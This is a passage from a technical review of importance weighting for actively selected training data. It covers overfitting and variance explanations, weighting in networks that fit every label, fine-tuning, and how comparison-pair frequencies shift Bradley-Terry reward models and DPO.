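How strongly this counts against the cancellation account depends on which bias was larger, and the paper is inconsistent about that. The introduction describes active learning bias as larger than overfitting bias in depth uncertainty networks. The section on overfitting describes overfitting bias as larger in these networks on the three datasets it shows (Boston, Concrete and Energy), but not in dropout networks. The next section describes active learning bias as much larger, at least on some datasets.

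The thesis suggests that the middle statement is a slip. According to its text, active learning bias was larger on Boston, Concrete and Power, while in dropout networks overfitting bias was much larger. But the caption of the thesis's overfitting graph mistakenly attributes more overfitting bias to the depth uncertainty networks than to the dropout networks, which contradicts both the thesis's text and the paper.

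The graphs support a more cautious reading. On Concrete, average active learning bias reaches a size of at most about 12, and the overfitting graph, which includes both kinds of network, goes up to about 10, so neither is much larger than the other. On Energy, active learning bias stays below about 0.6, while the overfitting graph extends to 5. On the yacht data, the overfitting axis runs to $10^{12}$, although the trained networks' test losses are around 1 or lower. An overfitting bias anywhere near $10^{12}$ would suggest a numerical problem.

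The measurements of the two biases also come from different stages of labelling. Murray measured active learning bias on a test set of one tenth of the data, which for Concrete is 103 rows. After 100 labels, the learner had labelled nearly all of that set, so the bias was close to zero. Overfitting bias was measured on networks trained with 50 to 100 labels from a pool of 824. At 100 labels, overfitting bias would therefore almost inevitably exceed active learning bias, and there is no overfitting measurement at ten labels to compare.

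So Murray and colleagues do not clearly refute the cancellation account, because it is uncertain how many datasets meet the account's conditions for a benefit. Their negative result, published as a five-page workshop paper, does show that reducing overfitting was not enough to make the weights useful. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), a separate paper with the same title as the thesis, uses LURE only to measure overfitting, not to improve training.

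### More variance in exchange for less bias

Murray and colleagues propose another explanation for both their own results and those of Farquhar and colleagues. They split the expected squared error of a trained model's predictions, apart from label noise, into squared bias and variance. Bias here is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many repetitions of selection and training. Variance is how widely the predictions of single runs scatter around that average. Overfitting to a small sample shows up mainly as variance, because a network that memorises its examples changes a lot when the examples change. Variance is never negative, so it adds to the error and cannot cancel a bias.

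On this account, weighting reduces the bias from selection but increases variance, so it makes a model worse when the added variance exceeds the reduction in squared bias. Suppose unweighted training gives a bias of 0.3, and weighting removes it but doubles the variance. For a simple model with a variance of 0.02, the error falls from $0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11$ to 0.04. For a flexible model with a variance of 0.10, the error rises from 0.19 to 0.20.

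Weights increase variance because they concentrate training on a few examples. Suppose a learner makes 90% of its draws from the highest-scoring tenth of the pool. In a large pool, each of these examples has a weight of 0.11 and every other example has a weight of 9. Out of 50 labels, about five come from the rest of the pool and carry 90% of the total weight, so the effective sample size is about six. That may be enough to fit a straight line reasonably well, but it is very small for a network with 80,000 parameters.

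Farquhar and colleagues found no such increase in variance for their network, but they measured the variance of the estimated loss of a fixed network. Training depends on the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. They also prove that the best selection probabilities for estimating a gradient differ from the best ones for estimating the loss, and that they differ from one parameter to another.

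With squared error, the loss is proportional to the square of the prediction error, but the gradient is proportional to the error itself. If two examples have the same input but one has a tenth of the other's prediction error, selecting examples in proportion to their losses makes the estimated loss exact. However, the example with the smaller error then has a weighted gradient ten times as large as the other's. Training steps can therefore be erratic even when the weighted loss is very precise.

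Murray and colleagues also argue that weighting helped the fitted line because it barely increased the variance of such a simple model. This doesn't match the measurements of the estimated loss, whose variance did increase with weighting, but the line itself may still have been stable. Even if the line's variance also rose, the result would fit their explanation as long as the reduction in bias was larger.

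The earlier argument about misspecification strengthens this account. Murray and colleagues assume that a neural network is flexible enough to have little bias of its own, so the bias from selection dominates. But if the network can represent the true function, the weights have almost no bias to remove, and they still add variance. A line fitted to a curve can't represent the true function, so there the weights do have bias to remove. This would explain both sets of results without any cancellation of biases, although with only a few dozen labels a network may be far from the conditions under which the argument holds exactly.

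Murray and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis and did not measure its two terms. One could test it by training many weighted and unweighted networks on separate actively chosen samples and averaging the predictions within each group. If variance causes the harm, averaging should remove most of the harm, and the weighted group should do at least as well as the unweighted one. If the weights remove a useful regulariser that acts on the average prediction, the weighted group should still do worse. Neither paper reports this comparison.

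### Temperature and a later replication

The two groups also selected examples at very different temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues used 10,000 for their Bayesian network, and Murray and colleagues used 10. In these papers, temperature means the softmax factor $\beta$, so a higher temperature makes selection less random. Murray and colleagues suggest that 10,000 comes close to always taking the top-scoring example, which would leave some examples with practically no chance of selection and undermine the weights.

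They raise this point about the linear results, but the value comes from the network experiments. In the linear experiment, the temperature was 1 and multiplied normalised distances instead of BALD scores. The temperatures also can't be compared directly, because their effect depends on how widely the scores vary. A score difference of 1 at a temperature of 10 has the same effect as a difference of 0.001 at 10,000.

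Farquhar and colleagues found a fairly consistent pattern at temperatures between 1,000 and 20,000. Murray repeated the bias experiments at 10,000, and the results matched theirs even less than the results at 10 had. Temperature therefore doesn't seem to explain why the weights failed to help.

These are early results on small models. The networks learned from small images or tables, and in Murray's training experiments they had at most about 100 labels. Farquhar and colleagues argue that using a simple dataset and network makes their finding stronger, because it shows that even a little complexity can make the correction useless. This assumes that the correction keeps becoming less useful as models grow, which their experiments did not test.

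*Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) replicates the original result on MNIST. It compares ordinary and weighted training for a small convolutional network that selects images by the entropy of its predictions, one label at a time. Weighted training gave lower accuracy under all four selection rules, although the paper shows this only in graphs. Three of the rules are fair tests, but the fourth always takes the top-scoring image, so no valid weights exist for it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), which does not involve active learning, found that the effect of weights on small networks fades as training continues.

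The replication also proposes its own correction, which adds the probability of the learner's past selections to the training objective. After 100 labels, chosen one at a time by entropy, this correction improved average accuracy across seven datasets by 6%. Its justification is doubtful. The learner made those selections with earlier versions of the network, so their probability does not depend on the parameters now being fitted. This is why the probability cancelled in MacKay's calculation.

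The improvement may simply come from regularisation. In the experiments with softmax selection, the added term amounts to the entropy of the network's predictions on its own training examples, so the objective rewards uncertainty about labels the network has already seen. With two classes, the objective for a single example is best when the network gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.78 instead of 1. This supports one part of Farquhar and colleagues' explanation, that networks trained on so few labels benefit from something that limits overfitting, but it does not show that active selection has that effect.

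## Do importance weights still matter in a network that fits every training label?

The overfitting and variance explanations both assume that weights can change which network training produces. If a network can fit all its training labels, they may not change it at all. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $m_i$ be the lowest value this loss can take. For any positive weights $w_i$,

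$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_i w_i\,m_i,$$

and the two sides are equal only when every loss is at its minimum. If some parameters achieve this, they and no others minimise the weighted sum, whatever the weights are. Weights change the minimiser only when the model has to accept a higher loss on one example to get a lower loss on another, as the straight line fitted to a parabola does.

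This holds even if the network predicts poorly on the population, as long as it fits all the labels it has, including any wrong ones. Selection can therefore still make the network's predictions worse, because it determines which inputs have labels, but weights cannot correct this.

A network with more parameters than examples usually has many minimisers. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, for squared error, importance weights do not affect which one training reaches. In a linear model, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point reachable this way fits every label, so weighted and unweighted training from the same start both end there. The proof also covers weights that change during training, as long as they settle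 at positive values, and it extends to very wide networks. Zhai and colleagues also fitted a linear model with 784 parameters to six MNIST images, five of a 0 and one of a 1, and reached the same parameters with and without importance weights.

### Cats, dogs and a thousand epochs

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary classifiers. They trained convolutional networks on 5,000 photographs each of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They weighted the two classes in 17 ways, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained nine networks with each weighting for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Then they recorded the share of test images each network classified as dogs.

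Early in training, this share followed the weights, but the effect then faded and, for most weightings, eventually disappeared. The networks without regularisation all ended with test accuracies between 80% and 85%. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Changing the weights therefore seems to have mattered no more than changing the random seed, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some chance variation.

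When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the network could still fit all of them, and the importance weights still had hardly any effect.

Three common training techniques gave different results:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect.
- Dropout did not.
- A residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation it behaved like the ordinary network. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.

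Removing examples of one class, instead of reducing their weight, did change the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This suggests that weights may not correct the bias from active selection. In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, the weighted networks converged by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect of weighting when the classes were equally large, but not when they were imbalanced.

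### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

Logistic loss needs a separate argument because it never reaches its minimum of zero. Let $z$ be an example's margin, the model's score in favour of the correct label. When $z$ is large, the loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5, which is a large change when margins are around 1 but a very small one when they are around 1,000.

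On separable data, which the model can classify without error, training makes the margins grow. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, scaling up its parameters lowers every loss, so the parameters grow without limit, but the decision boundary depends only on their direction. Examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and the direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. This boundary depends only on where the examples are, so counting one several times doesn't move it.

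Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that weighted gradient descent approaches the same direction. After $t$ steps on $n$ examples, the remaining gap is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\ln n + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\ln t},$$

where $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin, $M$ limits the size of the weights before they are scaled to sum to 1, and $p^*$ is a distribution concentrated on the examples nearest the maximum-margin boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast the gap closes but not where training ends. The denominator grows very slowly. Halving the bound means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million.

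The bound is smallest when examples close to the boundary have larger weights. If an active learner is more likely to label these examples, their importance weights are small, so correcting for selection might slow this convergence. Xu and colleagues also prove that a network without bias terms reaches the maximum margin whatever the weights, as an L2-type penalty shrinks towards zero, provided the network can separate the data.

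### Two points

Suppose the training data are a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (0, −1), and the classifier predicts positive when $\theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 > 0$. The margins are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The maximum-margin direction has $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, which puts both points 0.71 from the boundary. Unweighted training that starts from zero follows this direction throughout, because it treats the two points alike.

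Now give the positive example a weight of 8. With very small gradient steps, each parameter follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{w}{1+e^{\theta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta + e^{\theta} = 1 + wt,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. For large $t$, the parameters are close to $\ln(8t)$ and $\ln t$. Their difference settles at $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ while both keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1.

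| Training time $t$ | $\theta_1$ (weight 8) | $\theta_2$ (weight 1) | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.44 | 32° |
| 100 | 6.68 | 4.57 | 11° |
| 10,000 | 11.29 | 9.21 | 5.8° |
| 1,000,000 | 15.90 | 13.82 | 4.0° |

Weighted and unweighted training approach the same direction, but the weights still have a visible effect after very long training. The remaining angle between the two decision boundaries changes predictions only for inputs that lie between them.

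An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing indefinitely. If training adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ to the weighted loss, each parameter settles where $w/(1+e^\theta) = \lambda\theta$. The final angle is about 18° with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 8° with $\lambda = 0.001$, so the effect of a weight of 8 depends on $\lambda$. Byrd and Lipton object to relying on L2 regularisation for this reason, since the theory of importance weighting gives no way to choose $\lambda$.

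### Changing the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the disappearance of the weights' effect to the exponential tail of the logistic loss. They propose a loss that falls more slowly at large margins, in the simplest case in proportion to $1/z^\alpha$, where $z$ is the margin. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 8 turns $1/z$ into $8/z = 1/(z/8)$. The weight divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, so its effect doesn't fade as margins grow.

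For linear classifiers on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{(\text{margin of example } i)^\alpha}$$

among all separating directions of unit length. In the two-point example with $\alpha = 1$, this means minimising $8/\theta_1 + 1/\theta_2$, and the solution has $\theta_1 = 2\theta_2$. The angle stays at 18° however long training continues. The heavily weighted point ends up 0.89 from the boundary and the other 0.45.

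The ratio of the two distances grows as the cube root of the weight, so the weight of 8 makes one distance only twice the other. A similar cube root appears in their analysis of imbalanced classes. If one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other and the test data are balanced, the unbiased weight for the smaller class is $\tau$, but their guarantee requires a weight of about $\tau^3$. With that weight, and under their assumptions about the data, the test error can fall to zero as the problem grows, while the maximum-margin classifier can have an error of at least 1/8.

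They also trained networks past the point of 100% training accuracy. One task used cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other used photographs of faces in which some combinations of hair colour and sex were rare. Weights hardly affected networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual logistic-type loss. With the new loss, weighting raised test accuracy, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased it further. The advantage over weighted cross-entropy reached 9%. Discarding examples from the larger groups and training with cross-entropy was also a strong baseline.

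This shows that weights can influence a network that fits every training label. But the weights that worked best no longer make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the population risk. For actively chosen data, a developer would have to tune the exponent, preferably on a separate, representative set of labeled examples.

### Where the argument stops

Weights matter again when the model cannot fit every label. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting* demonstrates this on two interlocking crescents of points. A small neural network separated the crescents completely and ended with the same predictions under all weightings. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line, misclassified some points, and the weights determined which class those points came from. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the weighted loss on the part of the data that no line can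 separate has a single finite minimiser, which depends on the weights.

No network can fit every label if one annotator labels an input positive and another labels the same input negative. With a weight of 8 on positive labels and 1 on negative ones, the best predicted probability of a positive label is 8/9 instead of 1/2. But an active learner's weights depend on how it selected the input, not on the label. If both labels have the same weight, the best prediction is 1/2 whatever that weight is. So if a network can set the probability for each input separately, selection weights don't change its best predictions. They matter only if the model must compromise between different inputs, which even very flexible models may have to do. Kimura and Hino cite a proof that weighting can be necessary for misspecified non-parametric models, which have no fixed number of parameters.

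Strong regularisation forces such compromises, but ordinary amounts may not. Zhai and colleagues show that, for squared error, weighted and unweighted models can differ much only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), networks with standard regularisation fitted their training data almost perfectly, and giving more weight to the groups with the highest losses left accuracy on the worst group about as poor as ordinary training did.

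Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified model of this process, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows in the labels. With a tenfold imbalance, the slowest distinction takes 3.2 times as long as the fastest without weights and 1.13 times as long with them, though both versions reach the same end point.

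Small trainable parts are another exception. Developers sometimes keep a pretrained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which may have fewer parameters than there are examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work in this case, but that the usual ones are too weak if the aim is to make the error rates of two classes equal. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rarer class and $\delta$ the number of parameters per example. For squared error and normally distributed features, the best weight on the rarer class is

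$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and one parameter for every five examples, this gives a best weight of 7, whereas the ratio of class sizes is 4. The best weight approaches 4 as the number of examples per parameter grows. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight makes the two error rates equal.

### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

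Large pretrained models have more than enough parameters to fit a small dataset, but developers usually stop fine-tuning them long before the importance weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise pairs of sentences with the same meaning. With the most extreme importance weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four.

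More recent work confirms that weights can change the result considerably. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, give each example a fixed weight of $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its loss under the pretrained model and $\tau$ is the median of these losses. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice that loss gets 0.14. They fine-tuned an image classifier on six new datasets. Its accuracy on its original task fell from 70% to 20% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 65% with weighted fine-tuning. Weighting also lowered accuracy on the new tasks, from 89% to 84%. With Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, the weights preserved 5.4% more accuracy on earlier abilities but reduced accuracy on a mathematics test by 0.8%.

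When a learner favours hard examples, importance weights would often downweight them, as Sanyal and colleagues' weights do. Sanyal and colleagues, however, use their weights to keep the model close to its starting point. Correcting for active selection might therefore have the side effects of reducing forgetting and slowing learning of the new task.

Other recent methods also choose weights to improve performance rather than to correct for selection, with mixed results. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), two pretraining runs of 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments) differed only in how they weighted the losses on general and mathematical text. Adaptive weights raised the score on a mathematics test by 12 points and on a general-knowledge test by 0.8. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reweighting data sources helped models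 with up to 70 billion parameters predict validation text better, but did not consistently improve their performance on other tasks.

Whether weights help can depend on how they are computed. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) computes them from the gradients of individual examples. The weights were counterproductive when it used raw gradients, but became useful once it accounted for how the optimiser rescales the gradients. *PriFT* (2026) finds that weights on individual tokens work better when they are based on predictions from the frozen pretrained model than on those from the model in training, which change as it learns.

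## What does choosing the comparisons do to a reward model?

Selection weights change what a flexible network learns only if the network must compromise between inputs. Reward models must compromise more often than classifiers. A classifier can give every input its own probability, but a reward model gives each response one score, which enters every comparison involving that response. For any three responses, the reward differences from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must sum to zero. If annotators' choices don't fit this pattern, no reward model of any size can reproduce them all, and how often each comparison appears determines which choices the model reproduces best.

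### When the choice of pairs affects only precision

Let $n_{ab}$ be the share of comparisons that pair response $a$ with response $b$, and let $p_{ab}$ be the probability that an annotator prefers $a$. With unlimited data, the fitted rewards satisfy one equation for each response $a$:

$$\sum_{b\neq a} n_{ab}\,\big[\sigma(r_a - r_b) - p_{ab}\big] = 0.$$

The bracket is the error in the predicted probability, so training balances these errors, weighting each by how often its pair occurs. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the true rewards make every bracket zero, so they solve the equations whatever the frequencies are. They are the only solution, up to a constant added to every reward, as long as the comparisons link all the responses directly or through others.

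The frequencies then affect only the precision of the estimates. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that the fit converges to the truth under very general designs fixed in advance. Their bound on the error for a pair depends partly on its effective resistance, a term from electrical circuits. If each comparison is a wire between two responses, a pair's resistance is low when many wires connect it, directly or through other responses. Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons among three equally good responses. If each pair gets a third of them, every estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.089. If the pairs get 80%, 10% and 10%, the standard deviation is 0.069 for the first pair and 0.146 for the other two. These errors all shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate.

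An active learner deliberately compares some pairs more often than others. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes adaptive schedules that pair items of similar strength, because those comparisons are the most informative. If $p$ is the probability that the first response is preferred, one comparison gives $p(1-p)$ of information about the reward difference. This is 0.25 when the rewards are equal but only 0.045 when they differ by 3.

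### Three groups that disagree

Suppose the annotators form three equal groups. The first ranks the responses A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each group is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The log odds in favour of the winner are 0.69 in each pair, so they add up to 2.08 around the cycle instead of zero.

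If the learner asks about all three pairs equally often, symmetry makes the fitted rewards equal. Suppose it instead asks about A and B, B and C, and C and A in the ratio 8:1:1. The equation for C gives equal influence to A and B, which puts C exactly halfway between them. Writing $d$ for the distance from A to C, the equation for A becomes

$$0.8\,\big[\sigma(2d) - \tfrac{2}{3}\big] + 0.1\,\big[\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big] = 0,$$

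and the solution is $d \approx 0.28$. A therefore ends up 0.56 above B and 0.28 above C, even with unlimited data.

| Preference | Annotators who hold it | Predicted, equal sampling | Predicted, 8:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 64% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 43% |

The fitted model is close on the common pair but predicts the wrong majority on the other two. As with the line fitted to a parabola, the loss on the collected labels doesn't reveal the problem. It averages 0.661, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every response the same score. On an even mix of pairs, the fitted model's average loss is 0.713, which is worse than that baseline.

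Inverse-frequency weights restore the tie. Each A–B comparison gets a weight of $(1/3)/0.8 \approx 0.42$, and every other comparison gets $(1/3)/0.1 \approx 3.33$. Each pair then has a third of the total weight, so the equations are the same as under equal sampling.

The ranking depends on which pair the learner asks about most. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors. If one pairing is the most common and the other two are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the winner of the most common pairing first. A learner that asked mostly about B and C, where B beats C, would therefore rank B first.

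*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same cycle and notes that randomness in training would probably put one response slightly ahead anyway. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, a typical chance difference between two responses is about 0.05. That difference shrinks as the data grow, while the 0.56 difference from uneven sampling remains.

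Small differences in reward can have a large effect when the reward model is used to adjust a language model. The usual objective favours high rewards but penalises departures from the original model. Its ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means a weaker penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely and $\tau = 0.1$, the adjusted model gives answer A 94% of the time, although two thirds of annotators prefer C to A.

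### Evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is only approximate

Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two language models, ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), these scores assume unbiased sampling of pairs. They would not need that assumption if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, but Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) show in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that it is not. In 1.8 million votes, comparisons between versions of one language model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied, and those between models from one laboratory were 1.12 times as decisive. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. An active learner that pairs similar items would collect more of these comparisons.

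*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies this combination of an imperfect model and adaptive pairs. One of its selection rules compares every pair ten times, then chooses the two models with the highest current scores nine times in ten and a random pair otherwise. The paper defines the correct scores as those from a uniform mix of pairs. When sampling was uneven, nominal 90% confidence intervals based on human labels alone contained the correct scores less than 90% of the time.

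### The voting rule behind equal sampling

Equal sampling also affects how a reward model combines conflicting preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

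The equations above show why. With equal frequencies, they reduce to

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b\neq a} p_{ab}.$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda count. In the three-group example, every response has a Borda count of one half, which is why they tie.

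With unequal frequencies the sums no longer match, and the order can change even when majority preferences form no cycle. In an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use for another purpose, 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 90% prefer Y to Z. The average win rates are 60% for X, 65% for Y and 25% for Z, so equal sampling puts Y first. Solving the weighted equations shows that X comes first if the learner compares X with Y more than 1.5 times as often as it compares each other pair. X also comes first if the learner concentrates on close votes, asking about each of the two 60–40 pairs more than twice as often as about the 90–10 pair.

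Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants. X has the highest average utility in this example, because the people who like it like it very much. The uneven sample therefore produces the ranking that a utilitarian would choose, but only by luck, since comparisons don't reveal how strongly people feel and the selection rule isn't designed to favor average utility.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem for equal numbers of votes per pair and warns that it may fail otherwise. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs never meet, the Bradley-Terry ranking may differ from the ranking by win rate even if the model is correct. The observed win rates are not always the better guide, because a response that faces only strong opponents rarely wins, and the model correctly adjusts for their strength.

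*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the theorem, in which the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, which may favour some responses. The fitted rewards then rank the responses by their win rates against an opponent drawn from that distribution. The 8:1:1 ratio would arise this way if a language model generated each of A and B eight times as often as C. If a comparison between two identical responses counts as a draw, the win rates are 57% for A, 50% for C and 43% for B, which is the order of the fitted rewards. With four or more responses, an active learner's pair frequencies usually can't arise this way, and the fitted rewards need not rank the responses by any such win rate.

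Independent sampling also limits the possible harm. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the resulting policy. For the standard method with a reward model, this ratio has no upper limit if the comparison pairs are not i.i.d. This result concerns the worst population and the worst sampling, so it doesn't show that a typical active learner does serious damage.

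An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests how much the mix of comparisons can matter in practice. They used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to obtain harmful answers.

| Comparisons used for training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
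|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Nobody selected these comparisons actively, and the two halves differ in the annotators' instructions as well as in the pairs. Still, a learner that took most of its labels from one half would presumably move the reward model's results towards those in that half's row. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting such conflicts by training a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. In one version, the observed text explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the separate halves but only 53% for the combined data.

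### Weights for near-duplicates

Uneven data can also come from the pool. A language model may give the same answer in many slightly different wordings, and each wording counts as a separate opponent. If we add one near-copy of B to the three-group example and sample all pairs equally, A's average win rate rises to 56% and C's falls to 44%. A now ranks first, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

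Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and propose a weighted likelihood to remove it. They represent each response by a point, for example the numerical vector that a language model assigns to the text. A response's weight $w(a)$ is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss for a pair is then multiplied by both weights:

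$$-\sum_{a,b} w(a)\,w(b)\,p_{ab}\,\log\sigma(r_a - r_b) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r_a^2.$$

The second term is a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite. In their illustration, three responses lie at corners of a square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) lowers the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, so the pair has about the same influence as the original had alone. The other two weights change little. In the three-group example, letting B and its copy share B's former weight brings every weighted win rate back to one half.

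Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. It hardly affected the weighted method. They designed the test to show the problem and say it does not indicate how common near-copies are. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the weighted method's protection against near-copies also depends on how distance between responses is measured.

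These weights correct for near-copies in the pool, whereas inverse-frequency weights correct for how often the learner asked about each pair. The formula uses the proportion of wins in each pair, so it doesn't depend on how many times the learner asked about that pair. But a developer who applied the product $w(a)\,w(b)$ to individual comparisons would still get the wrong answer from the 8:1:1 sample if the three responses were equally far apart. Inverse-frequency weights recover the pool as it is, including any near-copies, so a developer who wants both corrections has to multiply the two kinds of weight.

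### A reward class that is too small

Pair frequencies can also change the result when all annotators agree and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This happens when the model cannot represent the true rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, demonstrate it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the language model itself as a reward function. The implicit reward of a response is

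$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. A network with fewer parameters than there are possible responses can produce only some of the conceivable reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the one that minimises the KL divergence from the true preferences, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs. If the network can't produce the true rewards, the frequencies therefore decide where the errors go.

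The example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a language model with a single parameter, $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely by the same factor, relative to the worst. The implicit rewards are therefore close to $\alpha$ for the middle response, $-\alpha$ for the best and 0 for the worst while the model stays near its starting point. A comparison between the middle and worst responses pushes $\alpha$ up, since annotators prefer the middle one. A comparison that includes the best response pushes $\alpha$ down. The table gives the solution to the weighted problem for several mixes of pairs.

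| Middle–worst : best–middle : best–worst | Learned reward of the best minus that of the middle |
|---|---|
| True difference | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.85 |
| 8 : 1 : 1 | −0.63 |
| Almost all best–middle | 1.00 |
| Almost all middle–worst | −2.00 |

When middle–worst comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others, DPO makes the best response less likely and the middle one more likely, and the average true reward falls below that of the original model. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels.

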